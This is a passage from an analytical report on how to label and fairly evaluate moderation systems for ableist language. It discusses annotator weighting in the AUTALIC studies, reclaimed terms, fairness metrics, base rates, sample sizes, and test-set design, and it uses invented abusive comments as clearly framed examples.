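Of 100 highly disputed posts, 48 used medical terminology or stereotypes. One defended applied behaviour analysis, a therapy intended to reduce autistic behaviours, for "low-functioning" people. Another sentence read "Autism or ADHD or otherwise, you still have to learn basic etiquette." An annotator noted that it requires autistic people to adapt to everyone else, but not the reverse. Many readers, including some autistic people, would find it ordinary advice.

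Three trained annotators labelled each sentence, and a majority labelled 242 sentences ableist. In total, the annotators used that label 1,023 times. The 242 sentences account for at most 726 of those labels, so in at least 297 other sentences, and possibly as many as 539, a single annotator saw ableism and was outvoted. This happened more often than a majority agreed that a sentence was ableist. Many of the outvoted annotators may have been wrong, but readers can't tell from the majority labels, so Rizvi and colleagues released the individual labels too.

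They also found that annotators who took longer to finish agreed less with the others (a correlation of −0.64), and they took this as evidence that the orientation mattered. The published p-value of 0.0096 would fit 15 data points. With nine annotators, it would be about 0.06, so the link is less certain than it looks. If the link is real, agreement may partly measure how well annotators remembered what they had just been taught.

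Group discussion has the same problem, because shared knowledge and social pressure can both raise agreement, and the agreement score can't separate them. Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, had six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, label sentences over several rounds and discuss their disagreements. Agreement rose from worse than chance to moderate as the annotators talked and the researchers simplified the labels, though each round used new sentences, so some of the improvement may be luck. After one discussion changed how they saw the word "atypical", the annotators changed their label for a clinical sentence about autistic children's "atypical response" to fear from implicitly to explicitly ableist. But they also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" when they worked in a group.

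### Giving some votes more weight

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, kept the vote but counted some annotators' labels for more than others'. Each annotator took three tests:

- The Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) measures autistic traits with 50 statements, such as "I often notice small sounds when others do not".
- The Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale (SATA) asks directly about attitudes, for example whether autistic people should have children.
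- An Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly someone pairs words about autism with pleasant or unpleasant words, as a sign of bias they may not admit to.

The researchers rescaled each result to run from 0 to 1 and reversed the IAT, so that a higher number always counted in the annotator's favour. They then calculated:

trust score R = (AQ + SATA + IAT) / 3

weight W = R / the average R in the annotator's team

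sentence score = (W₁y₁ + W₂y₂ + W₃y₃) / (W₁ + W₂ + W₃)

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose "ableist" and 0 otherwise. A sentence counts as ableist if its score is above 0.5.

The table applies this to the sentence about etiquette, with invented test results and votes.

| Annotator | AQ | SATA | IAT (reversed) | Trust score | Weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 1 |
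| Second | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0 |

The team's average trust score is 0.70, so the first annotator's weight is 0.81 / 0.70, or 1.16. The three weights add up to 3, and the sentence scores 1.16 / 3 = 0.39. An unweighted vote would have given it 0.33. Both scores are below 0.5, so the label is "not ableist" either way.

With the real weights, which ranged from 0.881 to 1.168, the first annotator could not have outvoted the other two, because that would take more weight than both of them had together. One person's vote in a team of three was worth at most 0.39, so two people who voted against the most trusted annotator would still reach 0.61. The formula therefore always returns the majority's answer when all three annotators have given a usable label.

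Rizvi and colleagues nevertheless report that weighting lowered the models' scores. They tested eight LLMs with seven kinds of instruction each, 56 combinations in all. The average kappa was 0.118 against the weighted labels, which was 0.012 lower than against the majority labels. Kappa fell in 84% of the combinations, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Since the formula can't reverse a complete two-to-one vote, the drop must have come from something else, such as sentences with missing labels or the way the analysis handled "needs more context".

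The researchers call the weighted labels a stricter standard and conclude that majority votes underrepresent autistic and autism-accepting views. That may be true, but the models' lower scores on these labels are poor evidence for it, because adding random mistakes to the labels would also lower the scores. They also support their method by noting that models told to answer as an autistic person agreed slightly more with the most trusted annotators (0.112) than with the autistic ones (0.099). This is an odd argument, because the paper also finds that the same models judge ableism poorly.

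One annotator shows how little these weights can do. This person gave 99.3% of sentences a label other than neutral, compared with 28% to 44% for the others, and agreed with nobody more than chance would predict. Someone who labels like that has probably misunderstood the task, whatever they think of autistic people. Under the formula they keep at least 88% of a normal vote, and in a team of three they decide every sentence on which the other two disagree. It would be simpler to retrain or replace them. (The percentages also don't fit the labels published with AUTALIC, only 22% of which were anything other than "not ableist", so the later study must have used different labels or counted them differently.)

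### When autistic annotators disagree

Weighting by autistic traits alone made no significant difference to the models' scores; only combining all three tests did. One reason may be that the three annotators with AQ scores in the autistic range differed from one another. Their IAT results varied much more than those of the other six, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.21. A high AQ score is also not a diagnosis, so "autistic" has a looser meaning in this study than in ordinary speech.

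The group's other 2026 paper, on how LLMs imitate autistic communication, reports an even sharper split. It compared the models' labels with those of two autistic annotators, who had at first disagreed on all 52 sentences. In the earlier *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues described two autistic students who explained 52 of their labels in writing, and presented them as labels both fully agreed on. If these are the same sentences, readers of that paper could not have known that the two people best placed to judge them had at first disagreed on every one.

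Annotators also disagree about reclaimed language, meaning slurs or medical labels that members of the targeted group use for themselves without contempt, such as "cripple" among some disabled activists or "aspie" among some autistic people. Even "autistic" has been used both as an insult by outsiders and as a statement of pride. The right label for such words depends on who is speaking, which annotators often can't find out. When AUTALIC's annotators disagreed over a sentence with a term like "low-functioning" and couldn't tell whether the writer was autistic, the sentence was labelled "not ableist" to avoid censoring an autistic person who was asking for advice. This rule is sensible, but it also clears some sentences in which outsiders use the term disparagingly.

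Language models make the opposite mistake. In one sample of sentences that AUTALIC's annotators had unanimously passed, Llama 3 flagged 42, and 29 of those came from discussions within the autistic community. The 2026 weighting study reports that models flagged "aspie" and "autie" in 68% of the cases where autistic annotators hadn't. This figure is rougher, because it comes from only 92 model outputs and, according to the study's appendix, language models did much of the coding.

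A word that one group has reclaimed can also demean another. Some people use "aspie" to set themselves above autistic people who have an intellectual disability or need more support, an attitude known as "Aspie supremacy". Rizvi and colleagues included a warning about it in the instructions for their models. Another disputed sentence in AUTALIC came from someone who had accepted being autistic and then felt "like an idiot". An annotator noted that "idiot" is a slur against people with intellectual disabilities. A panel of autistic people might reasonably see a member of their own community describing a bad day, while a panel of people with intellectual disabilities might just as reasonably see their old diagnosis used as an insult.

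Calling both panels "disabled annotators" hides this conflict. None of the studies discussed here compared how people from different disability communities label the same comments, so we don't know how often they would disagree. A majority vote within one community wouldn't fully solve this either. About 87% of autistic adults in the United States prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism", and a vote among them would overrule the other 13% every time.

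### Four ways to settle a label

Majority voting is cheap and easy to explain, and in a panel of five it usually limits the damage from one careless annotator. A platform's rules also apply to everyone, which is one reason to prefer labels that ordinary users could predict. A site that removed every comment one reader in five objected to would remove a lot of harmless speech. But four of the five annotators lacked the knowledge needed to judge the comment about posting every day, and a vote can't make up for that.

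A developer could instead ask people who have that knowledge. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal and colleagues had three "specialised rater pools" label the same comments: one of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters and one of people who were neither. The raters' identity significantly affected how they labelled comments about these groups. The study had no pool of disabled raters, but a developer could easily add one. If five people with chronic illnesses labelled the comment about posting every day, E might well be in the majority.

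It is hard to decide who belongs in the pool. A general disability pool may contain nobody with chronic fatigue syndrome, while a separate pool for every condition would be expensive and hard to recruit. Members would have to disclose their disability to the developer and then read abuse of people like themselves for hours. Smith and colleagues hope that AI could relieve disabled people of some of the work of educating others about ableism, but somebody would still need disabled people's labels to check whether it was doing this well.

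Weighting by experience is a compromise that lets everyone vote but gives some votes more weight. The AUTALIC team's figures show that small weights may leave every label unchanged. For E to outvote four other annotators, her vote would have to count for more than theirs combined. The developer might then as well ask only her, and would be relying completely on her being typical of people with her condition.

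The fourth option is to keep the whole spread of labels. The dataset would record that one of the five annotators found the comment abusive and, if she agreed to share it, that she has a chronic illness. *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026) argues for using such disagreement as a signal when training and evaluating models. *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the distribution of annotators' answers and learns how much each demographic characteristic matters. It also reports that ordinary LLMs, even when told to reason step by step, failed to reproduce the pattern of human disagreement. A developer therefore can't assume that a chatbot told to imagine five annotators will produce the same disagreements as five real people.

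Keeping the spread of annotators' labels preserves their disagreement, but it can't supply the views of people who weren't asked. If no autistic person was on a panel of five, the record can show unanimous agreement even where autistic people would have disagreed. The platform also still has to decide whether to leave the comment up or remove it, so whoever sets the threshold for removal makes the choice that the vote used to make.

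### Does choosing the annotators choose the answer?

Critics can fairly object that selecting or weighting annotators by their attitudes decides the test's result in advance. AUTALIC's orientation taught annotators that the medical view of autism as a deficit does harm. If the resulting labels treat deficit language as ableist, a model that classifies it as neutral will be marked wrong. Yet the researchers had largely settled that question before anyone labelled a sentence. A doctor, a parent or an autistic person who wants treatment might label the same sentences differently. If attitudes were weighted heavily enough, their disagreement would count as evidence that they were unreliable.

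The usual reply is that an unweighted vote isn't neutral either. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to reflect on how their backgrounds shaped their labels. Their paper, *Label from Somewhere*, argues that the usual process treats annotators as interchangeable and so hides the influence of their social position. Counting all five votes equally means assuming that E knows no more about accusations of faking than the other four. The developer has also already influenced the result by deciding whom to recruit and how to define abuse.

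The reply is right about equal votes, but it doesn't justify every alternative. Annotators chosen because they have lived with a condition are still free to disagree with the researchers, as the two autistic annotators did with each other, but choosing people for holding approved attitudes takes away much of that freedom. Some of the SATA's questions are a mild filter, since someone who thinks autistic people belong in institutions is a poor judge of what demeans them. Using the IAT to help decide how much an annotator's labels count is harder to defend. Each annotator took it only once, so slow reactions in one sitting could reduce their influence over hundreds of labels, and Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are more reliable when people repeat them.

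Testing a model against a stated view is also different from claiming that the view is true. A charity run by autistic people could reasonably want a filter that treats talk of curing autism as ableist, and AUTALIC's labels would suit that purpose better than a random panel's. A general platform that adopted the same labels would remove some ordinary medical discussion, including posts by autistic people. The dataset's terms of use address this concern by requiring the researchers' approval before anyone uses AUTALIC to develop or run automated moderation.

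## What would a fair evaluation for disability have to measure?

After settling on labels, a developer still has to decide which mistakes to count, in which comments and at which threshold. The usual fairness measures come from research on race, religion and sexual orientation, where a short list of group names captures much of the relevant language. A system that misses most disablist language would still score well on some of these measures.

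### Error rates for each group

Take all the test comments that concern one group, such as deaf people. The system flags some of the abusive ones (true positives, TP) and passes the rest (false negatives, FN). It also flags some of the harmless ones (false positives, FP) and passes the rest (true negatives, TN). For a group g, the two error rates are:

FNR(g) = FN(g) / (FN(g) + TP(g))

FPR(g) = FP(g) / (FP(g) + TN(g))

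If the test contains 40 abusive comments about deaf people and the system passes 18 of them, the FNR for deaf people is 45%.

A system satisfies equalised odds when both rates are the same for every group. Real systems rarely manage this exactly, so Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, add up how far each group's rate lies from the overall rate:

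false negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR(g)|

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(g)|

A large total means that the system treats some groups much worse than others, but it doesn't show which groups or whether their rates are too high or too low. The total also grows with the number of groups, so totals from tests with different lists of groups aren't comparable. The separate rates for each group are more useful.

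A system can also have equal error rates across groups and still perform badly. Equalised odds requires each group to have the same rate of missed abuse and the same rate of wrongly flagged posts. A system that misses 75% of the abuse aimed at every group meets the first requirement, and a system that never flags anything meets both.

The result also depends on how the tester decides which comments concern disability. A keyword search would miss "Funny how you can walk when you want to", so the FNR for disability would leave it out. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) improved on keywords by asking annotators which identities a comment refers to, with four options for disability. This would find a remark about "the girl with the white cane". But the annotators judged each comment without the conversation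 around it, so they would probably mark the remark about walking as referring to none of these identities.

### Swapping one name for another

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the perturbation test into a formal standard, counterfactual token fairness. A classifier meets it if, for every comment x,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in Φ(x)

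Here f(x) is the score for comment x, Φ(x) is the set of comments made by swapping one group name in x for another, and ε is the largest change in score the tester will accept. The "gap" is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over the comments x′ in Φ(x). Their basic toxicity model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, a gap of 0.96.

The test is good at catching classifiers that react to a group's name, because nothing else in the sentence changes. It also works for rare conditions, since the tester can write the sentences instead of searching for them. But a classifier that gave every comment the same score would pass. The test also leaves out comments that name no group, because Φ(x) is empty for them, so it gives no information about accusations of faking or other abuse that doesn't name its target.

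Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the score. Garg and colleagues note that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight". The same problem arises with many disability words, because people use "blind", "lame" and "dumb" as insults. When a football fan shouts at a referee, "Are you blind?" is a jibe in a way that "Are you Spanish?" isn't. Garg and colleagues avoided most of these cases by concentrating on harmless comments, which is sensible but means that their test mainly measures over-moderation.

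It can also be hard to find a suitable word to swap in. *BBQ* (2021), a hand-built test of bias in question answering, notes that sentences about disability often have no comparable term for the person who isn't the target of the bias. In their audit of five moderation APIs, Hartmann and colleagues paired "disabled" with "abled" and "disability" with "ability". With the second pair, "My sister has a learning disability" would become "My sister has a learning ability", which hardly anyone would write. If the score changed, the tester couldn't tell whether the classifier was reacting to the mention of disability or to the odd wording.

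A developer can also pass the test in a way that makes moderation worse. One method Garg and colleagues tried replaces every listed group name with the same marker, which guarantees a gap of zero for those names. The classifier then receives identical text for "How brave of a blind man to go shopping", a familiar kind of demeaning praise, and "How brave of a Spanish man to go shopping", which is merely odd, so it can't flag the first without also flagging the second.

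### Three AUCs instead of one

Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on a threshold but still distinguish false positives from false negatives. They divide the test comments into four sets: abusive and harmless comments about the group, D⁺(g) and D⁻(g), and abusive and harmless comments about everything else, D⁺ and D⁻. They call everything else the background. They then calculate three AUCs, each from a different pair of sets:

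subgroup AUC = AUC(D⁻(g) + D⁺(g))

background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC = AUC(D⁺ + D⁻(g))

background-negative, subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC = AUC(D⁻ + D⁺(g))

Eight invented comments are enough to show how they work.

| Comment | Set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "You're garbage and so is your team." | background, abusive | 0.85 |
| "Get lost, you pathetic liar." | background, abusive | 0.75 |
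| "That film was rubbish." | background, harmless | 0.35 |
| "The bus was late again." | background, harmless | 0.05 |
| "Blind people are a waste of money." | disability, abusive | 0.80 |
| "Funny how you can walk when you want to." | disability, abusive | 0.20 |
| "A stranger called me the r-word today." | disability, harmless | 0.78 |
| "I'm deaf, so please text me." | disability, harmless | 0.40 |

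In the background, both abusive comments outscore both harmless ones, so the AUC is 1. The three new AUCs are lower.

| Measure | Pairs in the right order | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 2 of 4 (0.50) | the classifier can't separate abuse of disabled people from harmless posts about disability |
| BPSN AUC | 3 of 4 (0.75) | harmless posts about disability score as high as ordinary abuse, so false positives are likely |
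| BNSP AUC | 3 of 4 (0.75) | abuse of disabled people scores as low as ordinary chat, so false negatives are likely |

The BPSN AUC falls because the post that quotes the r-word gets a higher score than "Get lost, you pathetic liar". The BNSP AUC falls because the accusation of faking gets a lower score than a complaint about a film.

Calculating all three is worthwhile because a classifier can do very well on one and badly on another. On simple template sentences containing the word "homosexual", the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, so it separated abusive sentences from harmless ones almost perfectly. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, which means that more often than not it scored a harmless sentence with that word higher than an abusive sentence about another group. After Jigsaw added harmless training examples, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91.

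Hartmann and colleagues used an older measure, the pinned AUC, and described it as the most reliable of its kind, citing Borkan and colleagues. But Borkan and colleagues proposed the three AUCs partly because the pinned AUC can mislead when groups contain different shares of abuse, and because a single number can hide opposite biases. The audit avoided the first problem by using equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples for each group, but it didn't avoid the second. Google's pinned AUC of 0.41 for disability therefore doesn't show on its own which kind of error the service was making.

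None of the three AUCs detects a shift in scores that leaves the order intact. Suppose a classifier raises the scores of all comments about disability slightly, but every abusive comment in the test still outscores every harmless one. All three AUCs equal 1, yet a site whose threshold lies in the wrong place will flag harmless posts about disability but no other harmless posts. Borkan and colleagues offer a further measure for this, the average equality gap. For abusive comments it is:

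positive average equality gap = ½ − P(background abuse outscores abuse of the group)

It runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and should be 0. A version for harmless comments works the same way. The simplest check on any of these measures is still to calculate the FNR and FPR at the threshold the site uses.

### When 5% of comments are abusive

A fair evaluation also has to convert error rates into numbers of comments. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 comments that mention disability, of which 5,000 are abusive and 95,000 are harmless. With a false negative rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 4%, the system leaves 2,500 abusive comments up and flags 3,800 harmless ones.

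The FPR sounds much better than the FNR, but 60% of the comments the system flags are harmless. If p is the share of comments that are abusive, the share of flags that are mistaken is:

(1 − p) × FPR / ((1 − p) × FPR + p × (1 − FNR))

The next table keeps both error rates the same and changes only p.

| Abusive share of 100,000 comments | Abusive comments left up | Harmless comments flagged | Share of flags that are mistaken |
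|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3,960 | 89% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 3,800 | 60% |
| 25% | 12,500 | 3,000 | 19% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 2,000 | 7% |

Many tests, including the API audit, use the mix in the bottom row because equal numbers make classifiers easier to compare. A site owner who reads such a test and expects 7% of flags to be mistaken could find a much higher share on their own site.

The table also shows that a system can have identical error rates for two groups, and so satisfy equalised odds, while a larger share of its flags are wrong for one of them. If 25% of comments about one group are abusive and 5% of those about disability are, then with identical error rates a flagged comment about disability is about three times as likely to be harmless. If the site deletes flagged comments automatically, people who write about disability will have a much larger share of their deleted comments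 removed by mistake.

The 5% is an assumption, and the real share, p, almost certainly varies between sites and between disabilities. A fair evaluation would therefore include a random sample of live comments, used only to measure p, and a separate test set with enough abuse to measure the FNR.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose a test has 90 abusive comments about one type of disability and the system misses 27 of them, an FNR of 30%. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

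1.96 × √(FNR × (1 − FNR) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 90) = 0.095

If a system misses 30% of 90 abusive comments, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 40%, a margin of about 10 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it to 3 points takes about 900 abusive comments. The margin is wider when comparing two disabilities. If the system misses 30% of 90 abusive comments about blind people and 40% of 90 about deaf people, the margin on the difference is about 14 points, so the true rates might be equal.

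An evaluation needs the 900 abusive comments for each type of disability it reports separately. Hutchinson and colleagues sorted their phrases into eight types, so covering them all would take about 7,200 abusive comments. If 5% of comments that mention disability were abusive, testers would have to label 144,000 of them at random to find that many. With five annotators per comment, that is 720,000 judgements.

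Easier ways to find abuse tend to bias the result. A search for slurs finds explicit abuse, and a search for high toxicity scores finds abuse that classifiers already detect, so either would make the FNR look too low. Generating 900 sentences by putting 30 names into 30 templates doesn't solve the problem either, because a classifier that fails on one template will probably fail on most versions of it. The 900 sentences therefore contain far less information than 900 separate comments.

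By these standards, the API audit had a reasonable sample for disability as a whole. Its ToxiGen test included 441 hateful texts about disabled people, which is enough to estimate the FNR to within 5 percentage points, although Hartmann and colleagues didn't publish that rate. If the texts were divided equally among eight types, the margin for each type would be about 13 points.

### A category with many unlike conditions

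This division matters more for disability than for most categories. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, argues that fairness for disabled people differs from fairness by race, gender or age mainly because disabilities are so varied. They also differ in severity and often change over time, and one person can have several. Machine learning models are built on patterns shared by many examples, so they tend to handle unusual cases badly or treat them as noise.

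Trewin gives the example of a job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. If an AI system picks 20 for interview and one of them is disabled, disabled people have their proportionate share. But suppose five of the disabled applicants use a screen reader or magnifier, and an inaccessible online test slowed them all down. The system could exclude all five and still pass a fairness check based on that proportion.

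An overall error rate can hide the same thing in moderation. Suppose two thirds of the abusive comments in a test contain slurs about intellectual disability, and the system misses 10% of them. The other third accuse people with chronic illnesses of faking, and the system misses 70% of those. The overall FNR is 30%, which is far from the rate for either group.

Trewin's argument concerns decisions about people, such as hiring, and some of it applies less directly to comments. A classifier can detect a threat without information about how severe someone's arthritis is. But the variety among disabled people matters in other ways. Someone whose ability to walk varies from day to day is an easy target for accusations of faking, and someone who became disabled last year may not use the word "disabled". Hutchinson and colleagues similarly note that some people would use the study's 56 phrases about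 themselves without identifying as disabled.

*How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People* (2021) agrees that disability is especially diverse, but points out that every protected category is diverse too. The difference may be one of degree, but it is still large enough to make a full breakdown by subgroup impractical. Trewin likewise says that nobody can test every possible subgroup, and that there will rarely be enough data to try.

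A workable compromise would group test cases differently for the two kinds of error. Word-swap tests take little effort, so testers could run them on the names of a hundred conditions to find harmless posts that score too high. For missed abuse, they could group comments by how the abuse works. People with multiple sclerosis, chronic fatigue or a rare joint disorder may all be accused of faking, and collecting 900 such accusations across conditions would be much easier than collecting 900 for each. However, the combined figure could hide a condition for which the system does unusually badly.

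### Why the API audit found no disability sentences

Existing tests fall well short of even this compromise. The word-swap experiment by Hartmann and colleagues was inconclusive for disability because it had only 31 real sentences and no templates, compared with 4,140 real sentences and 1,514 templates for Muslims.

Yet the set contained suitable templates. Dixon and colleagues built it by putting about 50 identity terms, including "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed", into simple sentences such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". Each term appears in 1,514 sentences, so those three give 4,542, the same number of disability sentences that Proebsting and colleagues counted. The audit searched only for "disabled", "disability", "disabilities" and "handicapped", none of which is in the set.

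Even with those sentences, the test would have been narrow. All three terms describe physical or sensory conditions, and the charts of results include no term for mental illness, autism or intellectual disability. The abusive templates are also so blunt that nearly anyone would recognise them as abuse.

Larger word lists exist. The 56 phrases from Hutchinson and colleagues also cover mental and chronic illness, and *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) lists about 30 English descriptors under "ability", from "Deaf" and "aphasic" to "neurodivergent". With either list, auditors could run a proper word-swap test for disability within days, but it would still measure only how classifiers score disability terms.

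Few real comments about disability are available for testing, since Civil Comments has hardly any about disabilities other than mental illness. Most tests also use short, standalone texts in English, and HateCheck's hateful sentences are nearly all explicit.

### What to put in the test set

A better test set would need several kinds of comment, each with enough examples to report by itself. The examples below are invented.

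| Kind of comment | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit abuse | "Blind people should be locked up." | abusive |
| Implicit abuse | "A free parking space and no job. Lucky you." | abusive |
| Counter-speech | "My teacher said deaf people can't do physics. She was wrong." | harmless |
| First-person account | "My epilepsy nearly killed me last year." | harmless |
| Reclaimed term | "Cripples' night out on Friday, who's in?", in a wheelchair users' group | harmless |
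| Context pair | "Nice to see you stand up for once." | abusive to a wheelchair user, harmless to a politician who has opposed a bad law |
| Overlapping identities | "Who let a blind lesbian adopt a baby?" | abusive |

Implicit abuse needs the most care. A tester could start from the 11 types of abuse that disabled creators described to Heung and colleagues, and collect examples of each. For polite prejudice, a tester could follow the hiring study by Phutane and colleagues, who wrote a definition and an example for each of eight harms. Four experts with experience of disability reviewed these before anyone labelled the main data. Without written definitions, a low FNR may only mean that the annotators and the model missed the same abuse.

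A context pair should count as correct only when the system labels both comments correctly. A classifier that receives only the sentence would label half of the comments correctly but get no pairs right. A language model that receives the thread could do better, and the pairs would measure by how much. Reclaimed terms need the same kind of test, with information about the speaker in only one version.

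A fair evaluation needs test comments written in each language by disabled people who speak it. Translation can turn an insult into a kind question, as happened in the Hindi study, and there is no reason to expect the same words to be reclaimed everywhere. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that their own phrases reflect English and American norms. A platform that operates in 50 languages won't get 900 examples of every kind of comment in each one, but it could at least publish which languages it hasn't tested.

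Testing overlapping identities requires a much larger sample. Eight types of disability, two genders and two sexual orientations make 32 combinations, or nearly 29,000 abusive comments at 900 each. It would be more realistic to choose in advance a few combinations where there is some evidence of a problem. LGBTQ disabled creators are one candidate, since they reported more frequent hate. Caste in India is another. In the hiring conversations that Phutane and colleagues studied, praise for being inspiring and tokenism (valuing someone for the diversity figures) increased by 10% to 51% when disability overlapped with gender and caste. That study measured what language models wrote, not what moderation missed, so it is only a hint about where to look.

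The evaluation should use the platform's own thresholds. If a site removes comments above 0.95 and sends those above 0.70 to a moderator, the evaluation should report an FNR and an FPR at both points, since wrongly queuing a post and wrongly deleting it do different amounts of harm. The figures should also reflect any other settings that affect the outcome, such as which of a service's scores the site acts on. If a language model returns only a verdict, without a score, the AUCs are of little use, but the two error rates still apply. Testers should run each comment several times because the verdict may change.

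Part of the test set should stay secret, and the testers should collect it independently of the developer. Jigsaw reports in its documentation that Perspective had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on test data it had held back from training, but Hartmann and colleagues found AUCs between 0.70 and 0.83 on the three audit datasets that Jigsaw didn't publish. The secret part would also need regular additions, because people invent new insults and models learn from whatever is public.

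### Fewer misses or fewer false alarms?

In the example with 100,000 comments, suppose a lower threshold cuts the FNR from 50% to 30% but raises the FPR from 4% to 8%. The system catches 1,000 more abusive comments and flags 3,800 more harmless ones, or nearly four more harmless comments flagged for each additional abusive one caught.

Whether that is worth it depends mostly on what happens to a flagged comment. If the site deletes it, the change looks too harmful, because many of the 3,800 will come from disabled people describing their own lives. If a moderator checks it within minutes, the site may reasonably accept the extra flags to catch 1,000 attacks. The same change could be right for a support group's live chat, where one cruel message can drive someone away, and wrong for a forum where people discussing medical treatment need words that classifiers tend to flag.

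An evaluation has to report each group's error rates as well as the gaps between them. Equalised odds requires error rates to match across groups but doesn't specify how high they should be, so a platform can close a gap by treating other groups worse. If it misses 50% of disablist abuse and 20% of racist abuse, it could equalise these rates by missing 50% of both. No fairness formula determines what the rates should be, and people who bear both missed abuse and wrongful flags should have a say in the target.

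A platform could also set a lower threshold only for comments about disability. That would reduce the FNR for abuse that mentions disability, but all the extra false alarms would affect people who write about it. It wouldn't help catch abuse that doesn't name a disability, because the system couldn't identify those comments as ones that need the lower threshold.

A better classifier can reduce both errors at once. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless sentences from Wikipedia articles to their training data, chosen because they contained identity terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. The false positive equality difference fell by 29% and the false negative difference by 16%, while the AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. These results cover all the identity terms together, so they don't show how much the classifier improved on disability terms. The improvement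 may also apply mainly to short comments. Borkan and colleagues used real comments to test a version of Perspective trained with this method, and they found clear gains on short comments but much less change across comments of all lengths.

### Testing without a list of disabled users

To find out whether a platform removes more posts by disabled users than by others, an evaluator has to know who is disabled. Trewin points out that systematic discrimination is difficult to detect without this information, but that people keep it private because they fear discrimination. The fear is well founded. In a field study that Trewin cites, applicants who disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome in a cover letter received 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect their work. Trewin also describes how ACT, an American testing organisation,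 passed college applicants' disability information on to colleges and sold it to third parties.

Asking people whether they are disabled would be better than having a platform guess from their posts. Some guesses would be wrong, and the correct ones would reveal things people had chosen not to disclose. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People* cites a warning that fairness measures based on disability inferred by AI are an "ethical minefield".

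Most of the test set avoids this problem because it classifies comments, not users. Dixon and colleagues designed their method for cases where nobody has demographic information about authors or readers. A tester can judge "I'm deaf, so please text me" to be harmless without knowing whether the writer is deaf. For context pairs, the tester can invent a recipient.

Test sets also carry privacy risks. If a public dataset contains a real post about a rare condition, readers may be able to find its author with a search engine, even if the post has no name attached. Testers could instead pay disabled people to write or rephrase comments, although these would be somewhat less realistic, and keep real posts in the secret part. Contributors should also be able to withdraw a post later, so the test set and its results will change slightly over time.

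A test based on comments would miss unfairness that doesn't depend on words, such as when the software flagged a blind TikTok user's videos because of where their face was on the screen. To detect errors like that, an outside organisation could recruit disabled and non-disabled volunteers, ask them to post similar material and record what the platform does with it. The volunteers would disclose their disability to the organisation for a stated purpose and a limited time, and the platform would never need this information.
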